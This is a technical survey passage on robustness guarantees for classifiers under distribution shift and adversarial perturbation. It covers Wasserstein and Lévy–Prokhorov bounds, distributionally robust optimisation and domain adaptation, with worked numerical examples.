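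One example in the paper uses the smallest convex region containing 500 random points from a disc of radius 1, and counts a new point outside this region as an error. For shifts with a W1 distance of up to μ = 0.001, the best of 30 values of R was 0.023, which gave the lowest upper bound on the error probability, 0.2088 with 99.9% confidence. The term μ/R contributes only about 0.04 of this bound, and the rest is the upper estimate of the error under attack.

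They then looked for harmful shifts of the allowed size. The worst one they tried moved points from just inside the edge of the region to just outside it, raising the error probability to 0.1178. The bound was less than twice this error, which is good for a bound that must hold for any original distribution.

In *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, Pantazis and Chong (2026) use the same bound to predict which regions a moving system will pass through. In their simulations, the error rate stayed below the bound. They warn that the ratio of the Wasserstein distance to the attack radius can become large if the distributions differ a lot and the radius stays the same.

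### W∞ and the Lévy–Prokhorov distance

Markov's inequality uses only the average length of the moves. If we know more about the individual lengths, we can often get a tighter bound.

Suppose that the W∞ distance between the target and the proxy is at most δ within each class. There is then a plan in which no input moves farther than δ, so the probability term disappears:

RA(h, D, ε) ≥ RA(h, Q, ε + δ).

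The only drawback is the larger test radius. An attacker who changes each input by at most ε creates a distribution within W∞ distance ε of the original. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves that a classifier's average loss under the worst such changes equals its largest average loss on any distribution within that distance. If labels stay the same when inputs move, robust accuracy at radius ε is therefore the lowest ordinary accuracy on any of these distributions.

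However, W∞ is very sensitive to outliers. If a generator produces one absurd image in a million, W∞ is at least the distance from that image to the nearest real one of its class. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance allows for a few such images. For a chosen δ, it is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that paired points are more than δ apart:

LP_δ(μ, ν) = min over couplings of Pr[ d(X, Y) > δ ].

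(The classical Lévy–Prokhorov distance is a single number, the smallest δ for which this probability is at most δ.) If we pair inputs only within classes, as for cwd, this is the smallest value that the probability term in our inequality can take. So

RA(h, D, ε) ≥ RA(h, Q, ε + δ) − LP_δ(D, Q).

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* that the distance LP_δ between two distributions is at most ρ exactly when we can turn one into the other by moving every point by at most δ and then moving a share ρ of the probability anywhere. The condition becomes W∞ ≤ δ when ρ = 0, because only the small moves remain, and total variation ≤ ρ when δ = 0, because only the arbitrary moves remain.

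The difference matters even when cwd is the same. In each row below, cwd is 0.05, and Markov's inequality with δ = 0.25 allows a loss of up to 20 points.

| Shift from proxy to target | Extra radius δ | Largest loss with Lévy–Prokhorov |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every input moves by 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 points |
| 0.5% of inputs move by 10, the others stay | 0 | 0.5 points |
| 20% of inputs move by 0.25, the others stay | 0.25 | 0 points |
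| 20% of inputs move by 0.25, the others stay | 0 | 20 points |

Using W2 helps in only some of these cases. If W2 is the same in every class, Markov's inequality for squared distances limits the probability term to (W2/δ)². When every input moves by 0.05, W2 is 0.05 and the accuracy loss at δ = 0.25 is at most 4 percentage points. When 0.5% of inputs move by 10, W2 is about 0.71 and the limit at the same δ is above 100%.

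Aolaritei and colleagues wanted to make conformal prediction robust to distribution shift. Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. It scores each possible answer by how badly it fits the input and keeps those that score at most q. Let F(q) be the share of true answers that score at most q on the original distribution. If the scores shift by at most δ, except for a share ρ that may change arbitrarily, the lowest possible share on the new distribution is exactly F(q − δ) − ρ.

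Our inequality also follows from this result. Let the score be minus the distance from the input to its nearest error. When the input moves, this score changes by at most the distance moved, and robustness at radius ε means that the score is below −ε. Lowering the cutoff by δ therefore means testing at radius ε + δ, and the subtracted ρ is the lost accuracy.

*When Environments Shift* (2026) extends this approach to safe planning in changed environments. The original guarantee of Aolaritei and colleagues holds on average over possible calibration samples, the labelled examples that set the cutoff. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) strengthens this guarantee so that it holds with high probability for the particular sample used.

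### Total variation

Robust accuracy is the probability of an event, namely that an attacker with radius ε fails. Total variation limits how much the probability of any event can differ, so

| RA(h, D, ε) − RA(h, Q, ε) | ≤ TV(D, Q),

where TV compares the two distributions of labelled inputs. The radius is the same on both sides, and the class proportions may differ. For any loss between 0 and B, including the worst loss under attack, the difference in averages is at most B · TV(D, Q).

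This bound handles rare but large errors well. If 1% of the images in an otherwise perfect proxy have wrong labels, total variation is 0.01 and robust accuracy changes by at most one percentage point at every radius, however far apart the classes are.

*On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) traces the bound for ordinary error to a 2010 paper by Ben-David and colleagues and repeats two objections from that paper: total variation is hard to estimate from samples, and the bound is too pessimistic because it allows a classifier's errors to fall on any set of inputs. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) adds that total variation tends to be very large.

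The total variation (TV) between real and generated images is probably close to its maximum of 1. Sehwag and colleagues found that even a four-layer network could tell the two apart with nearly 100% accuracy, for every generator they selected. With equal numbers of real and generated images, such a network's expected accuracy is at most (1 + TV)/2, so an accuracy of 99% implies a TV of at least 0.98. The bound would then allow a loss of 98 points, even if every generated image is very close to a real one.

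### Lipschitz losses

If a loss changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs of the same class, its averages on the target and the proxy differ by at most L · cwd(D, Q). This again follows from Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) applies the duality to each class to bound a model's loss on a new domain, and adds a term for differences in class proportions.

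The same bound holds for the worst loss under attack. Applying any perturbation to both x and z gives losses that differ by at most L · d(x, z), so the bound needs no extra term for the perturbation radius.

Accuracy is not Lipschitz, since an answer flips from right to wrong at the decision boundary. We can instead use a penalty that changes gradually. It is 1 if an input's nearest error is within ε, 0 if that error is at least ε + δ away, and falls linearly in between. Its Lipschitz constant is 1/δ, so its average changes by at most cwd/δ. This gives a second proof of the fixed-radius inequality and slightly improves it.

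In the numerical example, suppose 70% of proxy inputs are more than 0.75 from an error, 10% are at 0.7 and the remaining 20% are within 0.5. The inputs at 0.7 each have a penalty of 0.2, so the average penalty is 0.22, and the guaranteed robust accuracy on the target rises from 50% to 58%.

Bounds on ordinary training losses are less informative about accuracy. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true label. If the network's answer is wrong, that probability is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least 0.69. An average loss of 0.2 under attack therefore means an attacker can succeed on at most 29% of inputs, but an average above 0.69 gives no limit.

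A lower loss also does not always mean higher accuracy. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers by their worst average loss over all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance. They prove that, for cross-entropy and several similar losses, a classifier with perfect robust accuracy can do worse on this measure than one with almost none. They also found pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 that cross-entropy and classification error ranked in opposite orders.

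The constant L is another problem. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) describes bounds based on a global Lipschitz constant as often conservative, and *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) notes that the constant becomes extremely large for deep networks.

Kumar and colleagues avoid the constant by adding random noise to each input before the network classifies it. The probability of a correct answer then changes smoothly with the input, whatever the network is like. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate and distances in ℓ2, the accuracy of the noisy classifier changes by at most

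erf( cwd(D, Q) / (2√2 σ) ),

where erf is the error function from statistics. With cwd = 0.05 and σ = 0.25, this is about 8 points. An attacker who moves each input by up to 0.5 can raise the distance to 0.55, and the possible loss then grows to about 73 points. More noise reduces both figures, but it also makes the images harder to classify in the first place.

### Comparison of the bounds

Here "same classes" means equal class proportions, and all losses are upper limits.

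| Bound | What it controls | What it assumes | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theorem 1 | Average robustness | Same classes | cwd, as a distance |
| Fixed radius with W1 | Robust accuracy at ε | Same classes | Extra radius δ, and cwd/δ in accuracy |
| Fixed radius with W∞ | Robust accuracy at ε | Same classes, no move longer than δ | Extra radius δ |
| Fixed radius with Lévy–Prokhorov | Robust accuracy at ε | Same classes, at most a share ρ of moves longer than δ | Extra radius δ, and ρ in accuracy |
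| Total variation | Robust accuracy at ε, or any bounded robust loss | Substantial overlap, to be useful | TV times the range of the loss |
| Lipschitz loss | Average loss, with or without an attack | Same classes, a known constant L | L · cwd in loss |
| Noisy inputs (Kumar and colleagues) | Accuracy of the noisy classifier | Same classes, Gaussian noise | erf(cwd/(2√2 σ)), and accuracy lost to the noise |

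## Guarantees for every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance

The inequalities so far apply to a classifier that someone has already trained. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) brings the possible shift into the training itself. Instead of minimising the average loss on the training distribution Q, it minimises the largest average loss on any distribution P near Q:

min over θ of max over P with W(P, Q) ≤ ρ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P.

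The distributions within distance ρ of Q form a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ. If Q is the proxy and the target lies in the ball, the average loss on the target cannot exceed the inner maximum. The engineer needs only an upper limit on the target's distance from the proxy, not the target distribution itself.

Most work on this subject assigns an infinite transport cost to changing a label, so only inputs can move. W1 between two distributions of labelled inputs then equals cwd if their class proportions match and is infinite otherwise.

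### Attacks as Wasserstein balls

Adversarial training is a form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO). The worst attack of size ε causes the same expected loss as the worst distribution in a W∞ ball of radius ε, so the maximum over that ball splits into a separate maximum for each input, as in Mądry and colleagues' inner problem.

In a W1 or W2 ball, all inputs share one perturbation budget. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, He and colleagues point out that this makes the attacker strictly stronger than in a W∞ ball of the same radius. Images near the decision boundary need only small changes, which leaves more of the budget for the others. For small ρ, they approximate the worst-case loss as the ordinary loss plus ρ times the average size of the loss gradient over inputs for W∞, or its root mean square for W2. Inputs where the loss is steep therefore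 count for more in W2.

If we count errors and use W1, the best attack is to move the inputs closest to an error first and continue until the budget runs out. The distance from an input to the nearest error is hard to compute for a neural network, so Le and colleagues search for nearby errors and then work out how best to divide the budget among the inputs. They tested this on a CIFAR-10 network from Sehwag and colleagues that has 84.59% accuracy without an attack. At a radius of 8/255 in ℓ∞, its accuracy fell to 55.54% in the W∞ ball, 25.19% in the W2 ball and 12.89% in the W1 ball. These figures come from attacks, which may not find the worst distribution, so the true minimum may be lower.

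The guaranteed accuracy reaches zero when the radius of the W1 ball equals the average robustness, because a shift of that size can move every input to its nearest error. A W1 guarantee of accuracy is therefore useful only if the W1 distance between the target and the proxy is less than the average robustness.

### A shift and an attack in one ball

Suppose the target D is within ρ of the proxy Q, and an attacker then moves each target input by at most ε. Call the attacked distribution D*. By the triangle inequality,

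W(D*, Q) ≤ W(D*, D) + W(D, Q) ≤ ε + ρ.

A guarantee for every distribution within ε + ρ of the proxy covers attacks of size ε on any target within ρ of the proxy. This holds for W1, W2 and W∞, because an attack that moves no input farther than ε moves the distribution by at most ε in all three distances. Labels must stay fixed during both the shift and the attack.

Suppose ten equally likely proxy inputs are all classified correctly, at distances 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and so on up to 2.0 from their nearest errors. Let ρ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, so the ball has radius 0.15. In the W1 ball, turning the closest input into an error uses 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 of the radius, and the next two use 0.04 and 0.06. The remaining 0.03 is enough to move a probability of 0.0375 from the input at 0.8. At most 33.75% of the probability can become errors, so the guaranteed accuracy is 66.25%.

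This figure is conservative because the W1 ball lets an attacker concentrate the whole 0.15 on a few inputs, while the original attacker could move each target input by only 0.1. For the original attacker to cause an error, the shift must first bring an input within 0.1 of one. This uses 0.01 of the allowed distance for the closest input and 0.03 for the next, and the remaining 0.01 is enough to move a probability of 0.02 from the third. The true minimum is therefore 78%.

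| Allowed change to the proxy | Lowest accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Any distribution within 0.15 in W∞ | 100% |
| Any distribution within 0.15 in W2 | 79.3% |
| Any distribution within 0.15 in W1 | 66.25% |
| A shift of up to 0.05 in W1, then an attack of up to 0.1 on each input | 78% |

The fixed-radius inequality gives about 73% for the last row, with δ just below 0.3. It is better than the W1 ball here because it treats the attack and the shift separately.

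### Training with a price on movement

Searching over every distribution in a ball looks impossible, but duality reduces the search to a single number. Let c(z′, z) be the cost of moving an example from z to z′, and let W_c be the smallest average cost over all couplings. Then

max over P with W_c(P, Q) ≤ ρ of E_P[ L ] = min over γ ≥ 0 of ( γρ + E_Q[ φ_γ ] ),

where φ_γ(z) = sup over z′ of ( L(z′) − γ c(z′, z) ).

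Suppose an attacker who moves z to z′ incurs a penalty of γ c(z′, z), where γ ≥ 0. Then φ_γ(z) is the highest value of the loss minus the penalty that the attacker can reach from z, so L(z′) ≤ φ_γ(z) + γ c(z′, z) for every pair of points. Averaging this inequality over a coupling with an average cost of at most ρ shows that every γ gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) proves that the best γ makes this bound exact when the loss and the cost are continuous.

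In the numerical example, the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The attacker gains 1 − γr from an input at distance r from an error, or 0 if that is negative. At γ = 1.25, the attacker gains 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 from the first three inputs and nothing from the other seven. The average gain over all ten is 0.15, and γρ is 1.25 × 0.15 = 0.1875. The sum of the two is 0.3375, the same worst-case error rate as before.

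Sinha and colleagues fix γ instead of the radius when they train, and usually take the squared Euclidean distance as the cost. Each training step has two parts:

1. Take a training example z and use gradient ascent, starting from z, to find a point ẑ that nearly maximises L(θ, ẑ) − γ c(ẑ, z).
2. Update θ with a gradient step that lowers the loss at ẑ.

This resembles training with PGD, except that the attack has a penalty on distance instead of a fixed limit. The penalty, which is γ times the transport cost, also makes step 1 easier, because a large enough γ leaves the penalized loss with only one peak. If the gradient of the loss changes at most λ times as fast as the input, and the transport cost curves upwards at least as strongly as half the squared distance, then any γ above λ is large enough, and gradient ascent finds the peak quickly.

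The argument holds only if the network is smooth. Finding the worst input is NP-hard with ReLU, a common activation function with a kink at zero, so Sinha and colleagues used a smoother function called ELU. The penalty γ for moving an input must also be large, which keeps the moves small, so the method loses its guarantee if we ask for too much robustness. On MNIST, their choice of γ met the single-peak condition for 98% of the training examples.

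They also prove a certificate. With high probability, for all parameters, prices and radii at once, the worst-case loss in the ball around the true training distribution is at most

γρ + (average of φ_γ over the n training examples) + a sampling term of order 1/√n.

The certificate is tightest when ρ equals the average transport cost of the moves in step 1. It covers natural shifts as well as attacks, so if the training data come from a proxy distribution, it also covers attacks on any target distribution close enough to the proxy. When the transport cost is squared distance, W_c is the square of W2, so a ball of W2 radius 0.15 requires ρ = 0.0225.

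Sinha and colleagues concede that the sampling term may be too large for security-critical use, and they left it out when they plotted the certificate against test losses. Applying duality directly to a test set avoids this term, but the result covers only shifts of those test examples.

The certificate also bounds a loss, which may rank classifiers differently than their error does. Le and colleagues prove that the rankings by worst-case loss and worst-case error agree for all data and radii only if the loss is a positive multiple of the 0–1 error plus a constant for each label. The usual training losses do not meet this condition.

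In the MNIST experiments, every training method was at least 99% accurate on unperturbed images. The penalised method matched or beat standard adversarial training against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones.

### Lee and Raginsky's bound for a new domain

Lee and Raginsky apply the same minimax idea to domain adaptation, where the learner has labelled examples from a source distribution but only unlabelled inputs from the target. They assume that an invertible transformation turns each source input into a target input without changing the distribution of its label, as might happen when a sensor drifts. If this transformation is also the optimal transport map between the input distributions, the distance between the labelled distributions equals the distance between the input distributions. The learner can then estimate this distance without target labels, add a margin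 for sampling error, and use the result ρ̂ as the radius for DRO.

Let L be a Lipschitz constant for the losses, M an upper limit on their values, diam the largest distance between two data points, and C a measure of how rich the class of predictors is. For W1 with ℓ1 distances between inputs, the predictor that minimises the worst-case loss has a target loss that exceeds the best possible in its class by at most

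2Lρ̂ + 48(C + L · diam)/√n + 3M √( log(4/η) / (2n) ),

with probability at least 1 − η.

The first term follows from a short argument if we ignore sampling error. Let f̂ be the robust predictor and f* the best predictor for the target. The target lies in the ball, so the target loss of f̂ is at most its worst-case loss, which is at most the worst-case loss of f*. Any two distributions in the ball are at most 2ρ̂ apart, so the worst-case loss of f* exceeds its target loss by at most 2Lρ̂.

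Unlike older bounds for domain adaptation, this one contains neither the predictor's loss on the source nor a term for the disagreement between the best source and target predictors. But it does not show that robust training beats ordinary training, because a predictor that minimises the average source loss also satisfies the 2Lρ̂ bound. Its average loss rises by at most Lρ̂ from source to target, and the comparison with f* adds at most another Lρ̂.

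The constants are large too. With 50,000 examples, 48 · L · diam/√n is about a fifth of L · diam, which is the most the loss could vary over the whole data space. The role of L can change with the model. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) prove in *Bigger Is Safer* that, for a simplified transformer doing regression, the tolerable radius grows at least as fast as the square root of the dimension of its attention heads.

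### Certifying accuracy with random inputs

Kumar and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each input, which is one case of replacing each input x with a random draw from some distribution S(x) around it. Suppose that the total variation distance between S(x) and S(x′) is at most ψ(r) for any two inputs x and x′ at distance r. The probability of a correct answer then differs by at most ψ(r) between the two inputs. If ψ is concave, averaging over the optimal coupling shows that accuracy falls by at most ψ(ρ) on any distribution within W1 distance ρ of the original.

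The randomness can also come from changes other than pixel noise. For colour shifts, Kumar and colleagues multiply an image's red, green and blue values by random factors and measure distance by the base-2 logarithms of those factors. Doubling the red and halving the green is a shift of size √2, although it can change a large share of the pixel values considerably. A version that picks one colour channel at random had a certified accuracy of 87.1% on CIFAR-10 under colour shifts of any size.

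However, this distance is infinite between any two images that are not recolourings of each other, so it cannot cover the difference between real photographs and a generator's images. Kumar and colleagues say that fixed distances of this kind may not suit more complicated changes such as weather or facial expressions.

One of their experiments does use a proxy and a target. To stop others from training on their photographs, people can publish "unlearnable" versions with small perturbations that make a trained network fail on clean images. The published images are the proxy, the clean images are the target, and the limit on each perturbation also limits the W1 distance between them. Accuracy on held-out published images therefore gives a certified minimum for accuracy on clean images. With added noise, networks trained on perturbed CIFAR-10 images had similar accuracy on perturbed and clean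 images even with large perturbations, but the noise substantially reduced both accuracies. An engineer who uses generated images has no such limit and must estimate the distance.

### Overfitting and finite samples

In practice, the centre of the ball is a finite set of training examples. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that Wasserstein DRO suffers from robust overfitting, as ordinary adversarial training does. Robustness on new data starts to decline partway through training, typically soon after the first cut in the learning rate.

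They attribute robust overfitting to the difference between the examples and the distribution that produced them, and give the adversary a second budget to account for it. The adversary first moves the examples within a Wasserstein distance of ε. It may then switch to any distribution within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of γ. This divergence measures how much probabilities differ, and this γ is unrelated to the one in the dual form. In their experiments, adding the second budget significantly reduced robust overfitting.

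The accompanying theorem guarantees robustness at radius ε on new data only if training uses a somewhat larger radius, ε + σ. The guarantee fails with probability at most e^(−γn)(4/s)^m, where m is the number of balls of radius s needed to cover the data space and s shrinks as σ shrinks. For this bound to be below 1, γ must exceed m · log(4/s)/n. Liu and colleagues argue that m is manageable because images have far fewer effective dimensions (about 26 for CIFAR-10) than pixels.

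I doubt this is enough. If the data filled a 26-dimensional cube of side 1, covering it with ℓ∞ balls of radius 1/4 would take 2^26 (about 67 million) balls. With 50,000 images, γ would then have to exceed about 3,700, which allows practically any distribution. The evidence for the method therefore has to come from the experiments.

Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, compare the lowest worst-case loss achievable on n examples with the lowest achievable on the true distribution. For losses between 0 and β, the probability that one exceeds the other by more than a complexity term plus t is at most exp(−2t²n/β²). With β = 1, n = 50,000 and t = 0.01, this bound is about 1 in 22,000. Random fluctuation is therefore minor at this sample size, and the complexity term, which depends on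 the class of networks, probably matters more.

Their result holds at a fixed radius, as adversarial training requires, and assumes Lipschitz losses. It covers the ordinary pointwise attack and softer versions that allow adversarial examples outside the radius but penalize them. For classification, they prove a similar result for methods that also give more weight to the most harmful examples.

These theorems apply to the Wasserstein ball around the distribution that supplied the samples. If the samples come from a proxy for the target distribution, the guarantee covers the target only if the ball's radius is at least the Wasserstein distance between the two.

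### When the ball is too large

The main objection to DRO is that a ball large enough to contain the target distribution also contains many distributions that would never occur in practice. Guarding against those can make training too conservative.

A toy problem from Lee and Raginsky shows how this happens. The inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. Predictor A has a loss of 1 everywhere, while predictor B has a loss of 0 below 1 and a large loss, say 10, at 1 and above. Ordinary training picks B. In a W1 ball of radius 0.02, we get the worst distribution for B by moving the fifth of the inputs closest to 1 exactly to 1. Those inputs move 0.1 on average, so the W1 distance is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. B's average loss is then 2, while A's is still 1, so DRO picks A.

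Lee and Raginsky use the example to show that DRO rejects fragile predictors, and A would be the better choice against an attacker. But if all inputs drift upwards by 0.02, only 2% of them reach 1, and B's loss is 0.2. If they drift downwards, B's loss is 0. A's loss is 1 in both cases, so choosing A leads to a higher loss unless someone chooses the shift to do harm. Liu and colleagues likewise warn that too large a training radius may hurt performance on unattacked data.

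One reply is to choose a smaller radius and accept some risk outside the ball. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the loss on the actual target, where earlier theory mostly considered either the source or the worst distribution in the ball. For Lipschitz losses, the excess over the best possible target loss is at most the sum of four terms:

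- L times the distance from the target to the nearest distribution in the ball
- the most that the loss of the best source decision can rise within the ball
- the difference between the best achievable losses on source and target
- a sampling term of order 1/√n

A larger radius reduces the first term to zero once the ball contains the target, but it increases the second. The best radius for this bound can therefore be smaller than the distance to the target.

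Another reply is to keep implausible distributions out of the ball by assigning a high transport cost to the changes that produce them. Kumar and colleagues' colour distance does this, and Sinha and colleagues suggest an infinite cost for changes outside a chosen region of an image. This helps only if the engineer knows what kind of change to expect.

In robust satisficing, the user sets a tolerated training loss, slightly above the minimum, instead of a Wasserstein ball. The method then searches for the decision whose loss rises most slowly per unit of W1 distance from the training distribution. Li and colleagues' bound for this method replaces L with this rate, which is never larger than L, and adds the tolerated extra loss.

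They compare the two methods on a small example. The decision x lies between 0 and 1, the loss is |1 − xz|, and z is always 1 in training. Ordinary training chooses x = 1, and so does DRO with any radius below 1. Satisficing with a tolerance of 0.1 chooses x = 0.9. We can then work out the losses for a shift of 0.5 in either direction:

| Target | Loss with DRO | Loss with satisficing |
| --- | --- | --- |
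| z = 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| z = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

DRO has the lower worst-case loss if we know only that z will move by 0.5, but satisficing is better if we know that z will rise.

Li and colleagues reach a similar general conclusion. DRO has the advantage when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, because the size can be used as the radius. When the direction is known but the user greatly underestimates the size, satisficing can have the tighter bound. They also simulated a stock-ordering problem in which demand rises after training. Satisficing cost less than DRO when initial orders were cheap and the planner had greatly underestimated the rise. Its advantage shrank as initial orders became more expensive, and it eventually cost more than DRO when the planner had overestimated the rise.

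For generated images, an estimate of cwd gives the size of the shift but not its direction, which favours DRO according to this analysis. However, the simulations involved inventory decisions, and a deep network's Lipschitz constant may be too large for either bound to show which method is better.

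## When class proportions or labelling rules differ

Theorem 1 of Sehwag and colleagues compares inputs that share a label and assumes that each class is as common in the proxy as in the target. Real data often violate these conditions, and sometimes the target has no labels.

### Unequal class proportions

Write p for the class proportions in the target and q for those in the proxy. As before, r_y(x) is the distance from x to the nearest input that the classifier does not label y. Average robustness then changes by the sum of two parts:

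Rob(h, D) − Rob(h, Q) = Σ p_y · ( mean of r_y on D|y − mean of r_y on Q|y ) + Σ (p_y − q_y) · ( mean of r_y on Q|y ).

The first part keeps the target's proportions and changes only the inputs. By the proof of Theorem 1, it is at most cwd(D, Q) in size, with each class weighted by its frequency in the target. The second part changes only the proportions. If no proxy input is farther than B from an error, every mean in it lies between 0 and B. The positive differences p_y − q_y add up to the total variation distance between the class proportions, and so do the negative ones in absolute value. Therefore

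| Rob(h, D) − Rob(h, Q) | ≤ cwd(D, Q) + B · TV(p, q).

For example, let the positive class be at 3 and the negative class at −1 in both distributions, so that cwd is 0. The classifier's threshold is 0. The positive class makes up 50% of the target inputs and 90% of the proxy inputs, so average robustness is 2 on the target and 2.8 on the proxy. The total variation distance is 0.4 and B is 3, so the bound on the change is 1.2, while the actual change is 0.8.

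The bound is loose here because it allows for a class with no robustness. Since p and q both add up to 1, subtracting the same number from every class mean leaves the second part unchanged. We can therefore take B to be the difference between the largest and smallest class means. In the example, B is then 2 and the bound becomes exactly 0.8. If all classes are equally robust, B is 0 and their proportions do not matter.

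Unlike cwd, B depends on the classifier. For CIFAR-10, B cannot exceed 55 in ℓ2, the largest distance between two images, but using that value would add 0.55 to the bound when the class proportions differ by one percentage point. An attack gives a tighter limit, because the distance to any adversarial example it finds is at least the distance to the nearest error. If the attack succeeds within a distance of 2 on every proxy image, B is at most 2 and the same difference in proportions adds only 0.02. A weak attack overestimates B, which loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

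For robust accuracy at a fixed radius, each class mean lies between 0 and 1, so the correction is just the total variation distance:

RA(h, D, ε) ≥ RA(h, Q, ε + δ) − cwd(D, Q)/δ − TV(p, q).

The extra loss can be 40 points when 50% of the target examples and 90% of the proxy examples are positive. An engineer who knows the target's proportions can remove this extra loss by weighting the proxy examples to match them.

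### Wrong labels in the proxy data

Suppose that a share η of the proxy inputs with label y really comes from another class z, and that the proxy is otherwise perfect. Then Q|y is a mixture of D|y, with weight 1 − η, and D|z, with weight η. For any function f, the difference between its means under D|y and Q|y is η times the difference between its means under D|y and D|z. Taking the largest difference over all 1-Lipschitz functions gives

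W1(D|y, Q|y) = η · W1(D|y, D|z).

If 1% of the labels are wrong and the two classes are 10 units apart, the distance for class y is 0.1, a fifth of a perturbation radius of 0.5. With 5% wrong labels, the distance is 0.5, as much as if every image in the class had moved by the full radius. The cwd is 0.01 if only one of ten equally common classes has 1% wrong labels, and 0.1 if all ten do.

The effect on a particular classifier is usually much smaller. Suppose a classifier has an average robustness of 0.8 on the correctly labelled images of class y and classifies the mislabelled images as class z. These count as errors, so their distance to an error is 0. The average falls from 0.8 to 0.792, a drop of 0.008, while the bound allows 0.1. For robust accuracy, the fixed-radius inequality with cwd = 0.1 and δ = 0.5 allows a loss of 20 points, while total variation limits the loss to one point.

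The bound is so much larger because it also covers classifiers whose errors are 10 units away from the data. If we know no input in either distribution is farther than B from an error, we can rule out those classifiers. Then r_y changes by at most B however far an input moves, so the proof of Theorem 1 still works if we replace the transport cost d(x, z) with the smaller of d(x, z) and B. With B = 2, 1% wrong labels add at most 0.02.

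The theorem applies to a fixed classifier, so it does not cover how training on wrong labels changes the classifier. This effect matters for generated images when another network supplies their labels.

### Targets without labels

We cannot compute cwd without target labels, because it compares the distributions class by class. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the engineer has labelled examples from a source distribution, which serves as the proxy, but only unlabelled inputs from the target. Bounds in this field use the W1 distance between all source inputs and all target inputs, and add a term to account for the missing labels.

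In *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport*, Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2016) proved that the target error is at most the source error plus W1 plus λ, the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier under consideration can achieve. They measure the distance between inputs after a kernel has mapped them into another space, and they assume that the loss varies smoothly in that space. Their finite-sample version adds terms that shrink like 1/√n, but it applies only above a minimum sample size that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

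Shen, Qu and colleagues (2018), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, replaced the kernel with a Lipschitz condition. Labels are 0 or 1, a predictor's output lies between 0 and 1, and its error is the average difference between output and label. If no predictor's output changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs, then

target error ≤ source error + 2K · W1 + λ.

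The proof compares the predictor h with h*, the predictor that achieves λ.

1. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the average disagreement between h and h* on the target.
2. Both outputs change by at most K per unit of distance, so their disagreement changes by at most 2K. By duality, the average disagreement on the target is at most that on the source plus 2K · W1.
3. The disagreement on the source is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.
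4. The two errors of h* add up to λ.

With a source error of 5%, K = 0.5, W1 = 0.1 and λ = 2%, the target error is at most 17%. If we round outputs to the nearer label, each wrong answer has an error of at least 0.5, so up to 34% of answers could be wrong.

The bound can ignore the labels in W1 because the term λ accounts for differences in labelling. In the earlier example of two clusters with swapped labels, W1 was 0 and all robustness disappeared. Any predictor's errors on those two distributions add up to 1 at every input, so λ is 1 and the bound is true but useless.

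The same example shows why nobody can estimate λ without target labels. Suppose the source and target inputs have the same distribution, and the target labels follow either the source's rule or its opposite. Unlabelled target data look the same in both cases, however much there is. But λ is near 0 if the rules match and some predictor fits the source well, and it is 1 if the rules are opposite.

So the engineer needs either some target labels or an assumption about the labelling rule. Shen and colleagues assume that one rule holds in both domains, and Lee and Raginsky avoid λ by assuming a label-preserving transformation. Such assumptions can fail even on ordinary data such as product reviews, where "quiet" is praise for a kitchen fan but probably not for a loudspeaker.

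Shen and colleagues also turned their bound into a training method. One network converts inputs into features, a second classifies the source features, and a third estimates W1 between source and target features. The first network is trained to keep both the classification loss and the estimated distance small. Average accuracy rose from 77.8% with source data alone to 82.4% on 12 pairs of Amazon review categories, and from 85.4% to 92.7% on 12 pairs of small image collections. The best competing methods reached 82.2% and 92.0%, so most of the gain came from aligning the features and little from using W1 to do it. The tests did not include adversarial attacks. The figures for every method are the best results from a search over settings, and an engineer without target labels could not choose the settings in the same way.

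Aligning features can also increase λ. A network could map the target's positive inputs onto the source's negative ones and vice versa. The distance between the features would then be 0 and the source error could be low, but every answer on the target would be wrong.

### The bound under attack

The proof of Shen and colleagues' bound also works for adversarial errors. Let the robust error be the average of the largest error within the perturbation radius ε. As with Lipschitz losses in general, the attack leaves the Wasserstein term unchanged, so

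robust target error ≤ robust source error + 2K · W1 + λ_ε,

where λ_ε is the smallest sum of robust errors on the source and the target for a single predictor. This last term can be much larger than λ.

Suppose the source has its negative class at 0 and its positive class at 10, while the target has them at −6 and 4. Both classes are equally common in each distribution, and we use 0–1 loss. A threshold at 2 classifies everything correctly, so λ is 0. At a radius of 3, a classifier can be perfectly robust on either distribution alone but not on both, because an attacker can move a negative source input from 0 to 2 and a positive target input from 4 to 2. Whichever label the classifier assigns at 2, it fails on half of one distribution, so λ_ε is at least 0.5.

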